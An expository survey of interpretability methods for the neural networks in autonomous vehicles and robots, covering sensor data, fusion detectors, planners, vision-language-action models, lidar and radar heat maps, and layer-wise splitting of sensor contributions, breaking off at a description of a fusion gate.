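# Interpretability of the neural networks that steer vehicles and robots

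## What the models take in and put out, and what it means to interpret them

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Many of its current methods come from work on language models, which take in and put out text. In vehicles and robots, related networks take in camera images, laser scans and radar echoes, and their outputs control steering, braking and arm movements. A wrong output can injure someone within a second. After an accident, the manufacturer, the investigator and the regulator all have reason to ask how the network produced that output.

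Older driving software was easier to interpret. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the conventional design as a chain of modules for perception, localisation, planning and control. An engineer can inspect what each module passed to the next and trace a failure to its origin, though early mistakes also grow as they pass down the chain. End-to-end learning replaces the chain with one network that maps sensor data to driving commands. All parts of the network are trained for the final task, and it no longer has the outputs between modules that engineers used to inspect.

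### What the sensors measure

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. It shows the edges, colours and lighting that a network needs to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it contains no distances. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It produces a point cloud, a list of points in three-dimensional space, each with a value for how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released *nuScenes*, a driving dataset from cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar accurate to about 2 centimetres. The number of lidar points on an object falls quickly with distance, from as many as 12,000 at 3 metres to no more than about 100 at 80 metres.

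Sensors have improved a good deal since then. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, recorded German city traffic with seven lidars that together produce about 906,000 points per frame, compared with roughly 35,000 in nuScenes. Their cameras capture 72.5 megapixels per frame, compared with 8.4 in nuScenes. An explanation that scores every input therefore needs proportionally more scores.

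4D radar, the current automotive type, uses radio waves to measure range, horizontal angle, vertical angle and, through the Doppler effect, speed. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the Doppler reading covers only motion towards or away from the sensor. After correction for the car's own motion, a pedestrian walking at speed *v* and at an angle θ to the line of sight has a Doppler speed of *v* cos θ, which is zero at a right angle. A pedestrian who steps straight across the car's path is close to this worst case, so the system has to recover the sideways movement from successive frames or from another sensor.

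Much of a radar measurement never reaches the network. In the dataset behind *STAR* (2026), a method for processing raw radar data, one frame has about 65 million cells (64 steps of Doppler speed, 256 of range, 107 of horizontal angle and 37 of vertical angle). The usual processing chain keeps only responses above a threshold and passes them on as a sparse point cloud. A weak echo from a pedestrian half hidden by a van may fall below the threshold, and no explanation of the network's output can include it. Wu and colleagues add that antennas and thresholds differ between devices, so a network may learn one device's processing and little about radar in general.

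### One pedestrian, four models

Suppose a car drives down a street at 40 km/h and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

A fusion detector combines data from several kinds of sensor inside one model and produces a list of objects with their positions. Combining the data is difficult because the camera gives a perspective view and the lidar gives points in space. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) brings both onto a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the surroundings from above. An image network first turns each picture into a coarse grid of vectors. For each vector, it predicts the probability of each of 118 depths between 1 and 60 metres, then places a copy of the vector at every depth along the line of sight, scaled by that probability. Six cameras yield about two million such points. The model pools all points that fall into the same cell (0.4 metres wide, for example),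 flattens the lidar data onto the same grid and stacks the two. Convolution layers, which combine neighbouring cells, then correct small misalignments.

For the pedestrian, the camera provides a human shape spread along a ray, and the lidar fixes the distance. The model outputs a peak in a map of scores for the class "pedestrian", along with a size, an orientation and a velocity. After the convolution layers have mixed the two sources, no number in the grid can be assigned to a single sensor. Working out the sensor contribution, the part of the prediction due to camera or lidar alone, therefore requires a separate method.

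Motion forecasting models estimate where road users will go next. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of vision datasets, the dominant kind takes in finished tracks of each road user, often with a map, but no raw sensor data. *TrajFlow* (2025), for instance, takes in one second of past movement and up to 768 map lines, and predicts six possible paths over the next eight seconds. For a pedestrian who has just appeared, it has only a fraction of a second of movement to use, and the six paths might include crossing, stopping and turning back. Whether the pedestrian was looking at the car cannot affect these paths, because the input contains no image. An explanation of this model can therefore refer to other road users and parts of the map, but not to pixels.

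An end-to-end planner uses one network to turn sensor data into a planned path, without separately built perception and planning modules. One successful design scores a large set of candidate paths and follows the best one. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, trained such a planner, GTRS, on 16,384 fixed candidates. In use, it scores 8,192 of them plus 100 that a second network generates for the current scene. The planner learns to imitate rule-based scores. *DriveSuprim* (2025) describes this training for a similar planner. A simulator grades each path on criteria such as traffic-light compliance and lane keeping, and the network learns to predict these grades from the sensor data, along with how far the path is from the one the human driver took.

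*SparseDriveV2* (2026) builds each candidate from a geometric path and a speed profile. In the pedestrian case, the car's path down the street stays the same, and the decision to brake is a choice between two speed profiles along it. The output need not identify the pedestrian. But GTRS has a separate output for each grade, as Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way*, so an engineer can at least check whether the predicted collision grade led to the rejection of the faster candidate.

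A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot or driving policy built on a vision-language model. It takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely studied VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes two or three camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint angles. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network with 300 million parameters, the action expert, generates the movements. The action expert computes 50 successive movement commands together, called an action chunk. At 50 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second. If a robot carrying laundry finished each chunk before computing the next, it would not react to a person stepping out of a doorway in front of it until the current chunk ended.

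The action expert produces its chunk by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into a plausible output in small steps. In training, the software takes a recorded chunk *A*, draws noise ε of the same shape, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The network *v* receives this mixture and the observation *o*, and learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the real movements. Training minimises the average of

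$$\lVert v(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

(The paper prints the target as ε − *A*, which has the wrong sign for its own update rule.) In use, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten steps:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

So one chunk takes ten passes through the action expert, and different noise can produce a different chunk for the same scene. Anyone comparing two runs has to hold the noise fixed or average over many draws. Some newer designs change the starting point. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), for example, begins from the movements the robot has just made.

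The basic layout has lasted. The action expert in *π*0.6* (2025) has 860 million parameters, outputs joint angles and gripper commands, and draws on the activations of the rest of the model (the vectors of numbers that its layers produce for a given input). The company's next model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present in *π0.7*, pairs an expert of the same size with a language model of 4 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. *Rho* (2026) writes the actions of many different robots into one vector of up to 32 numbers. The same entry may stand for a joint angle on one robot and a hand position on another, so even the output can't be interpreted without knowing what each entry means for that robot.

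### What people want from an explanation

After a near miss, an investigator may want to know which parts of the camera image made the planner brake so late. The investigator needs a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a trained network's output afterwards, without changing the network. A researcher may ask more generally which activations represent a person near the kerb and whether braking depends on them. This is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study the network's internal computation and test their account by intervening on it. A designer can try to avoid the need for such analysis by building a model that is readable from the start, for example one that also outputs a labelled map of the scene or a sentence about its manoeuvre.

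Some of the literature draws these lines differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues sort methods into post-hoc and intrinsic, and put accounts of a network's internal structure in the post-hoc group along with heat maps. The difference between the two matters in practice because a heat map only describes one output, while a claim about a mechanism can be tested by changing the mechanism and checking whether the predicted effect occurs. With readable models, the risk is that a sentence the network produces about why the car braked is another output, and may not describe the computation that applied the brakes.

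Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computed. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, and an explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, most people would accept a heat map that highlights the outline of a pedestrian. One way to test its faithfulness is to replace every trained weight in the network with a random number and draw the map again by the same method. The network can no longer tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so if the map still highlights the outline, the method was tracing edges in the picture rather than showing what the network had learned. Such a map would add no support to a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

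A map that changes with the weights has passed only a minimum test. Motzkus and Bernhard list several ways heat maps can still mislead in a driving model. The network may have responded to lighting or weather, which has no location to highlight, or to the car's speed, which is not in the image. In GTRS, they also found high attribution in the centre of the image caused by the way the convolution layers step across it.

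An explanation can also look wrong and still be accurate. If a planner braked because of a lamp post, a map that highlights the lamp post is an accurate explanation of the planner's mistake, and a reviewer who rejects the map as implausible discards useful evidence of a fault in the network.

### The tools

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to an output. The same idea works for numbers inside the network. Motzkus and Bernhard use

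$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

where *f* is the output, $z_i$ one internal number and $\bar z_i$ its average over the dataset. The derivative gives the slope of the output with respect to $z_i$, and the bracket gives the distance of $z_i$ from its usual value. Their product estimates how far the output would move if $z_i$ went back to average. It is cheap, because one backward pass through the network yields every score, and it is only an estimate, because a slope holds exactly only for tiny changes.

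A linear probe is a linear model trained to estimate some quantity from a network's activations. If a weighted sum of the activations accurately gives a pedestrian's distance on drives the probe was not trained on, the activations contain that distance in an easily readable form. The network may still not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of robot policies, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) therefore remove the direction the probe found and check whether the robot's actions change.

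Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, to find out what they cause. Record the planner on a street with the pedestrian, run it on the same street without, and copy the activations of one layer across. If the planner now brakes for an empty road, that layer carried what the braking depends on. Grant and colleagues extend this from one pass through the network to a whole rollout, a complete attempt at a task, by overwriting the activations at every time step *t* of attempt B with those from attempt A:

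$$H_t^{B} \leftarrow H_t^{A}$$

Single numbers inside a network often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to pull these apart by rewriting an activation vector *x* as a few active features from a large learned set. An encoder *E* turns *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and a matrix *D* turns the list back into an approximation of *x*. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

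$$\lVert x - D\,E(x) \rVert^2$$

TopK sparsity keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z* and sets the rest to zero. Grant and colleagues use *k* = 64, with four or eight times as many features as *x* has numbers. Each column of *D* is one feature, a direction in activation space. Training doesn't label the features, so a person has to look at the scenes in which each one is most active and decide what those scenes have in common, and sometimes there is no good answer.

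Steering a model means raising or lowering one of its features as it runs, to change its behaviour. With an SAE, one multiplies $z_i$ by a chosen factor and passes the altered reconstruction to the next layer; a factor of zero switches the feature off. Steering can test whether a feature's name is right. If lowering the "pedestrian ahead" feature does not change the braking, either the name is wrong or the planner does not depend on the feature. Steering may also correct faults, and Motzkus and Bernhard use it this way, suppressing features that they link to driving errors.

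### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing scores a model's outputs against recorded data, which stays the same whatever the model outputs. If the planner fails to brake, the next frame still shows the street as the human driver encountered it. In closed-loop testing, the outputs change what the model receives next, so a small drift to the left shifts the next view to the left, and the model bases its next decision on that view.

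Navhard, a benchmark for planners, scores a planner on real recordings and then on synthetic continuations of the same scenes. The strongest version of GTRS scored 96.0 out of 100 for lane keeping on the real recordings and 53.9 on the continuations. Li and colleagues note that the synthetic images contain blur and distortion, which may account for part of the drop. These flaws cannot account for all of it, because the score of a planner that received the true positions of all objects and no images also fell, from 99.3 to 73.7.

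An explanation can go wrong in the same way as a score. A feature that seems harmless on recorded frames may matter once its effects build up, and an SAE with a low reconstruction loss may still disturb a robot enough to make it fail. Grant and colleagues therefore use more than 420,000 rollouts as the ground truth for claims about mechanisms, and they count an SAE feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it changes what the robot does. Nobody can run that test on a real street with a pedestrian stepping out, so it has to be done in a simulator, and Motzkus and Bernhard call the gap between simulated and real driving a foundational problem.

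## Heat maps for lidar and radar

The first heat maps for driving networks explained steering from camera images. *VisualBackProp* (2016) applied the method of that name to networks that predict the steering wheel's angle, and *Deep Steering* (2017) lists its steps. The method averages the activations of each convolution layer over all channels to get one coarse picture per layer. It enlarges the deepest picture to the size of the previous layer's, multiplies the two point by point, adds the averaged picture back in, and repeats this down to the first layer. Regions that were active at every depth stay bright. As a network trained on a public set of recorded drives, lane markings gradually stood out in its maps. In *Deep Steering*, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley also stood out.

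None of these steps uses the steering angle, so two networks with the same convolution layers would produce identical maps for the same input, even if one turned left and the other right. The method shows where a network was active, but not whether that activity affected the steering. According to a footnote in *VisualBackProp*, no standard measure of the quality of such maps existed at the time.

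### What replaces a deleted measurement

A lidar or radar measurement matters to a detection if removing it would change the detection. But the network still needs an input, so removing a measurement means replacing it with something else, and whether the detection changes depends on the replacement.

The usual way to remove part of a camera image is to replace its pixels with black. Black is also a valid measurement of a dark coat, so blackening every pixel of a pedestrian leaves a dark, pedestrian-shaped patch that a detector may still recognise. Lidar points can be deleted without a substitute, because a point cloud can have any number of points. But if the pedestrian had really been absent, the laser pulses would have reached the wall behind, and deleting the pedestrian's points does not add the points the wall would have returned.

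A radar cell always contains some receiver noise, so a block of exact zeros is unlike anything in the network's training data. Some networks receive each echo as a complex number, split into a real and an imaginary part. Setting only the real part to zero may not remove the echo. For example, an echo of 3 + 4*i* becomes 4*i*, which changes its phase and reduces its strength from 5 to 4.

Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022), in *XC*, ran into this problem with integrated gradients, an attribution method that changes the input gradually from a baseline *x′* to the real input *x* and averages the slope of the output *f* along the way:

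$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Their baseline was zero, so an empty cell in the detector's grid scored zero whatever the slope. But empty cells are informative, because a pedestrian's box is usually full of lidar points, while a car's is mostly empty, with points along the car's outline. Motzkus and Bernhard's formula uses the average value as its baseline, so it would at least give an empty cell a score wherever that cell usually contains something.

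Other researchers move points instead of deleting them. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) starts with all of an object's points at one corner of the region around it and moves them to their true positions in 25 steps, collecting gradients along the way. An earlier method moved points to the object's centre, assuming that points there carry no information. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this assumption fails on real lidar data, where a driver visible through the side window may help a detector recognise a car.

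### OccAM's Laser, step by step

OccAM deletes random parts of a point cloud thousands of times and records how well the detector still finds the object. It needs no access to the detector's weights or activations.

Deleting points one by one would create far too many combinations and would almost never remove, say, one whole side of a car. Schinagl and colleagues therefore divide space into cubes with 20-centimetre edges and keep or delete all the points in a cube together. They rotate and shift the grid at random each time, so the same points do not always share a cube and each point gets its own score. They argue that these deletions resemble partial occlusion, which is common in traffic. However, a real obstacle would also add points of its own.

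The method then has to correct for distance. The number of points on a surface falls with the square of the distance, so a car that returns 800 points at 10 metres returns about 50 at 40 metres. Keeping a random tenth leaves 80 points on the near car and 5 on the far one. The detector may find the near car every time and the far car never, and in both cases the deletions reveal nothing about which points mattered. OccAM therefore keeps a cube at distance *r* with probability

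$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

where ρ(*r*) is the average density of occupied cubes at that distance and λ is a constant. Schinagl and colleagues set λ so that a cube 25 metres away survives with probability 0.15. With this correction, the average similarity score hardly varied with distance. With a fixed probability, it depended strongly on distance, and the maps would have been informative only within a narrow range.

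The similarity score compares each new detection with the original one. It is zero if the class differs or the boxes do not overlap. Otherwise it is the product of four numbers: the new confidence, one minus the shift of the centre in metres, the overlap of the two boxes after alignment, and one minus the rotation in radians. For example, if the detector still finds the car with a confidence of 0.8, a shift of 0.2 metres, an overlap of 0.9 and a rotation of 0.1 radians, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

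After 3,000 rounds, the attribution of point *j* is its average score over the rounds in which it survived:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\omega_j^i}{\sum_i \omega_j^i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score in round *i*, and $\omega_j^i$ is 1 if point *j* was kept in that round and 0 if not. A point that doesn't affect the score gets the overall average rather than zero, so only differences between points are meaningful. Processing one scene takes about 50 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

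Schinagl and colleagues tried this mainly on PointPillars, a detector that groups points into vertical columns, using the driving dataset KITTI. The head and shoulders scored highest for pedestrians. Licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly, scored highest for cars, along with roof rails and window pillars. When they trained a PointPillars model without reflectivity values, its maps shifted to the edges of the car, which is consistent with reflectivity having made the plates stand out. The maps also helped explain mistakes, such as a false detection in which the detector had apparently taken the upper rear edge of a dumpster for a roof rail.

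The detector sometimes still reported a car after every point inside the car's box had been deleted. The heat maps linked these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground. Such a map can score only points that exist, so when the detector relies on a gap, the map marks the ground around it.

OccAM found that roof points and window pillars mattered most when SECOND, another detector that Schinagl and colleagues tested on KITTI, detected cars. Two later methods gave different results. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines patterns in the detector's activations with gradients, and found that SECOND relied mainly on the four corners, and on the roof only when it predicted the car's height. You and colleagues' maps show an L-shape along the edges of the box, with lower and sometimes negative scores in the middle, where the roof would be. Some of the disagreement may come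 from separately trained copies of the detector, and You and colleagues included only cars 5 to 8 metres away. But the three methods also make different interventions, and an engineer who saw only one map would not know how much it depended on the choice of intervention.

### Using attributions to catch false detections

The XC study used attributions without having a person look at them. Gu and colleagues reasoned that a well-founded pedestrian detection should depend mostly on data inside the pedestrian's box. Their "explanation concentration" score is the share of the larger attributions that fall inside the predicted box, widened by 20 centimetres on each side. They calculated it for about 67,000 detections from each of three PointPillars models on KITTI, and for 94,000 detections on a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo.

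The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen true detection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. The concentration score shown is the variant that usually did best, which counts the cells with negative attribution from a plain gradient.

| Score | KITTI, all | KITTI, pedestrians | Waymo, all | Waymo, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar points in the box | 0.720 | 0.832 | 0.701 | 0.614 |
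| Explanation concentration | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.793 | 0.651 |
| Detector's own class score | 0.971 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.927 |

The detector gives every detection a class score without extra computation, and this score outperformed the attributions throughout. Combining the two helped mainly with pedestrians who had few lidar points. The improvement was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more true detections and admits fewer false ones. A small network that received both the score and the attributions raised this area from 0.492 to 0.540 for pedestrians with fewer than 100 lidar points, but only from 0.911 to 0.920 for those with more.

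Integrated gradients produced maps that looked cleaner than the plain gradient's but did much worse at this task. For KITTI pedestrians, their average area was 0.149, compared with 0.547 for the plain gradient. Gu and colleagues suspected that the zero baseline was the cause. When they dropped the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ so that empty cells could receive nonzero scores, the pedestrian figure rose to 0.321, although the result for cars fell slightly.

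### Why radar maps are hard to read

A heat map is harder for a person to check on a radar range-Doppler map than on a camera image, where pedestrians look familiar. The axes of a range-Doppler map are distance and Doppler speed, so shapes in the map do not correspond to shapes in the street. Two cyclists at the same distance and Doppler speed share a cell even if one is on the left and the other on the right.

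A single object can also appear at several speeds, as a radar snapshot in *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) shows. When a car drives at 10 metres per second, the top of each wheel moves forward at 20, while the part touching the road is momentarily at rest. A highlighted echo at 20 metres per second may therefore come from the wheel of a slower car. Indirect reflections add ghost objects. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) note in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* that a small change in viewing angle can considerably change the echo of the same vehicle. A viewer therefore has little basis for judging whether a highlighted cell makes sense.

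Published attempts to explain radar networks are few, and the main ones concern rooms or simulations, not roads.

Sun, Servadei and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks*, applied SHAP to a network that counts people in an office. SHAP divides an output among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the score for "two people" is 0 with neither of two input cells, 0.6 with only cell A, 0.2 with only cell B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 0.65, and B's is 0.25. An absent cell again needs a substitute value, and Sun and colleagues do not state which one they used. The choice matters because their network receives the real and imaginary parts of each echo separately.

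The training data contained about 1.5 million frames with up to eight people. For each frame that the network got wrong, Sun and colleagues compared the SHAP map for the wrong count with the map for the right one, and gave the frame more weight in retraining if the two differed strongly. Accuracy started at 65.81%, and after ten rounds it was 3% higher than with equal weights (the abstract gives up to 4%). Weights based on the network's confidence did worse, so the SHAP values apparently contained information that the confidence did not. This does not establish that the maps were faithful, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether they were.

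Grad-CAM, a common method for camera networks, weights each channel of a convolution layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. Trinh (2026), in *Generative Latent Alignment for Interpretable Radar Based Occupancy Detection*, applied it to range-angle maps, which are easier to read because their axes are distance and direction. The network classifies a room as empty or occupied by comparing its activations with two text descriptions of radar heat maps, one for an empty room and one for a room with a person present.

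The heat map for "person present" peaked on the strongest echo, while the map for "empty room" spread along bands of background reflections. The map for a person must depend on more than the brightness of the input, because it became almost uniform when Trinh substituted unrelated descriptions, such as clouds in the sky. A map that only copied brightness would have peaked on the strongest echo whatever the description. The evidence is one example per class, with no numerical scores.

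Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to a few other radar networks. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) separates the radar part of a fusion model from the rest, then applies Grad-CAM to it. *A Migration-Assisted Deep Learning Scheme for Imaging Defects Inside Cylindrical Structures* (2026), on radar scans of tree trunks, includes a warning that applies equally to cars: the highlighted zones are those to which the output is most sensitive, but the network may also rely on others.

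In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025), Lu, Gursoy and colleagues explained a network that schedules a simulated radar. Every 2.5 seconds, the network divides the radar's time between tracking up to five targets and scanning for new ones. Its input is 16 numbers, including each target's position and a tracking cost that measures how uncertain that position is. The researchers modified LIME, a method that varies the input at random, records the network's decisions and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

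Ordinary LIME varies each number independently, so it can produce a nearby target with the tracking cost of a distant one, which rarely happens in practice. Lu and colleagues vary the other 11 numbers and use a second network to fill in the five matching tracking costs. This lowered the average error between the linear model and the scheduler from 2.27 to 1.95, but raised the time per explanation from 0.42 to 1.70 seconds. If those errors are in seconds, they are very large, because no decision can exceed 2.5 seconds. Lu and colleagues also let the linear models run the radar themselves. Those from the modified version scored slightly higher than the network they were meant to explain (44,900 against 43,900), so a high score is evidently not proof that a model matches the network.

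Engert and colleagues test whether the radar data support a network's prediction, rather than producing a heat map. They calculate the echoes that a vehicle with the predicted position, size and heading should produce, including those from its wheels. If a slightly rotated vehicle would fit the measured echoes better, they correct the heading. On 1,192 real frames, the share with heading errors of 5 degrees or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%. The check does not explain how the network reached its prediction. It is also weaker when only one side of the vehicle is visible, and its settings are specific to one sensor.

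### Testing the maps

A deletion curve is the usual test of a heat map. The tester removes the highest-scoring measurements first and tracks how fast the detection gets worse. If removing measurements at random does as much damage, the heat map's ranking is no better than a random one.

Lidar maps have passed this test. Schinagl et al. removed points only inside detected boxes, because random deletion across the whole scene would mostly have hit irrelevant points and made OccAM look better than it is. Detections worsened faster than under random removal when they removed the top-ranked points first, and more slowly when they removed the lowest-ranked first. You et al. cut the view of nearby cars into slices one degree wide and ranked these by a map averaged over many scenes. PointPillars no longer detected any of the cars once they removed the 30 top-ranked slices, whereas they had to remove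 all 50 when choosing at random. Shifting the points along the laser's path instead of deleting them made almost no difference, so the replacement problem did not affect this result.

OccAM's curve is not a fully independent test of its map, because both are made by deleting points. A good result confirms that the map's ranking predicts the effect of deletion, but it doesn't show that deletion is the right way to measure a point's importance. The curve by You and colleagues tests an average map for all cars, so it could look good even if the map for an individual car was wrong.

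The test with randomised weights is rarer. The paper by You and colleagues cites the test's original 2018 paper as a reason to avoid raw gradients. But neither they nor Schinagl, Gu, Sun or Trinh and their colleagues report running the test on their own maps. Trinh and colleagues come closest by changing the text descriptions, which alters what the network learned but leaves the radar input unchanged.

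For radar, Sun and Trinh report no deletion curves either. To run one, a researcher first has to decide what to write into the deleted cells. Noise recorded in an empty scene would be closer to a real measurement than zeros.

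## How much each sensor contributed to a fused prediction

A heat map for a single sensor ranks that sensor's measurements against one another. With a fusion detector, an engineer also wants to know how much of a detection came from the camera and how much from the lidar or radar. Three different quantities can measure this: the weight that a fusion layer gives a sensor, the part of the output that an attribution method assigns to the sensor (the sensor contribution), and the change in the output after removing the sensor.

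A single network unit is enough to show that they differ. A ReLU, a very common non-linear step, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose it receives 3 from the camera, −1 from the radar and a constant bias of 0.5, so it outputs 2.5. Without the camera, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0, so the output drops by 2.5 rather than 3. Without the radar, the output is 3.5. Now suppose the 3 and the −1 were originally 6 and −2, and the fusion layer multiplied both by 0.5.

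| Quantity | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the fusion layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Part of the output assigned to the sensor | 3 | −1 |
| Change in the output without the sensor | −2.5 | +1 |

The camera and radar have equal weights, although the camera raised the output and the radar lowered it. Unlike the removal effects, the assigned parts add up to the output once the bias is included. The SHAP values are different again, at 2.75 for the camera and −0.75 for the radar.

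The removal effect can be defined in different ways. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) defines a model's dependence on a sensor as the absolute change in its output scores when that sensor's data are missing. The radar lowered the output by 1, so it scores 1, the same as if it had raised the output by 1.

### Splitting the output layer by layer

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, LMD, for calculating the assigned parts for a whole network. LMD keeps a camera part, a radar part and a bias part separate through every layer. Convolutions are linear, so the network can process the three parts one by one and the results add up to the original output. This does not work for a ReLU, which is nonlinear. Applied separately to 3, −1 and 0.5, it gives outputs that total 3.5, but applied to their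 sum it gives 2.5.

LMD therefore runs the network twice. In the first pass, the network receives all sensors as usual, and the software stores the ratio of output to input for each activation unit *j* in layer *l*:

$$c_j^l = \frac{o_j^l}{u_j^l}$$

Here $u_j^l$ is the number the unit receives from all sensors and the bias together, and $o_j^l$ is the number it passes on. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it was not. In the second pass, LMD replaces the activation with multiplication by the stored ratio, separately for each part *m*:

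$$h_{m,j}^l = c_j^l\,h_{m,j}^{l-1}, \qquad m \in \{\text{camera, radar, bias}\}$$

In the example the ratio is 1, so the parts remain 3, −1 and 0.5.

LMD handles normalisation layers, which rescale activations, separately. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by γ and adds β, and all four are constants once training ends. LMD multiplies each part by γ/σ and adds the remaining constant, β − γμ/σ, to the bias part. Layer normalisation instead calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current input. LMD can centre each part on its own mean because averaging is linear. The standard deviation is not linear, so LMD stores it in the first pass and reuses it in the second.

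Every step of the second pass is now linear, and the network's output *F* for a camera input $x_c$ and a radar input $x_r$ splits exactly:

$$F(x_c, x_r) = h_c + h_r + h_b$$

As long as the stored values stay fixed, the camera part of the split also depends only on the camera input, and the radar part only on the radar input, which Park and colleagues call the separation property. LMD needs two passes regardless of the number of sensors. Shapley values need one pass for every combination of sensors, or four for two sensors and eight for three.

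Park and colleagues tested LMD on versions of SimpleBEV, a model that marks the cells of a bird's-eye-view grid occupied by vehicles, using 6,019 samples from nuScenes. They replaced one or two sensors' data with data from an unrelated frame, then measured the correlation between each sensor's part of the prediction before and after the replacement. A replaced sensor's part should change, giving a correlation near 0, while an untouched sensor's part should stay the same.

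| Model | Replaced | Correlation for replaced sensors | Correlation for the untouched sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-radar | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Camera-radar | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Camera-lidar | Lidar | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Camera-lidar | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Three sensors | Camera and radar | 0.14 and 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Three sensors | Camera and lidar | 0.15 and 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Three sensors | Radar and lidar | 0.04 and 0.20 | 1.00 |

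Without the linear second pass, the untouched sensor's correlation in the camera-radar model was only 0.76 for the camera and 0.22 for the radar. (The mean squared errors printed for the camera-lidar baselines match the camera-radar ones digit for digit, presumably by mistake, so that comparison is of little use.)

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test keeps the ratios from the original frame. The camera part therefore cannot respond to new radar data, even if the camera's actual contribution would have changed. A score of 1.00 confirms that the arithmetic is right. The camera's score of 0.44 in the camera-lidar model may have a similar cause, because ratios from the original scene can preserve some of that scene's layout after the images have changed.

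### What the frozen ratios hide

Suppose the radar term in the ReLU example is −4 instead of −1. The sum is −0.5 and the output is 0, so the stored ratio is 0 and LMD assigns zero to the camera, the radar and the bias. Without the radar, the output would be 3.5. If this unit helps to detect pedestrians, the radar has suppressed a detection, and an investigator who looks only at LMD's parts will not see this at this unit.

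Other interactions end up in the bias part. This part contains no sensor data, but when Park and colleagues displayed it alone, it still showed some ability to detect vehicles. They explain that, because of the stored ratios, the network's constants pass through the units that the sensors switched on in the first pass and form a pattern that resembles the scene. In networks with attention, a layer may also multiply camera values by radar values. The product belongs to neither sensor, and LMD puts it in the bias part, as Park and colleagues found with the camera-radar detector CRN.

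They also divided the bias part between the sensors with SHAP, which puts the interactions back into the sensor contributions but makes the separation less clean. In the camera-radar model, the correlations for the untouched sensor were then 0.94 and 0.89, compared with 0.69 and 0.67 for SHAP alone. An engineer who uses plain LMD should check the size of the bias part, since a large one means the split leaves much of the detection unexplained.

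### Whether a gate value measures reliance

Some fusion models contain a gate, a small network that sets each sensor's weight anew for every object or scene. Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues (2026), in *Li-ViP3D++*, describe one in a model that detects road users and predicts their paths. The model keeps a vector *q* for each road user and collects an image vector $v_I$ and a lidar vector $v_L$ at that road user's estimated position. From these three, the gate calculates two positive weights, $\gamma_I$ and $\gamma_L$, that add up to 1. The new vector is

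$$q' = P(\gamma_I v_I,\ \gamma_L v_L) + q + p$$

where *P* is a small network that combines the two weighted vectors and *p* encodes the position.

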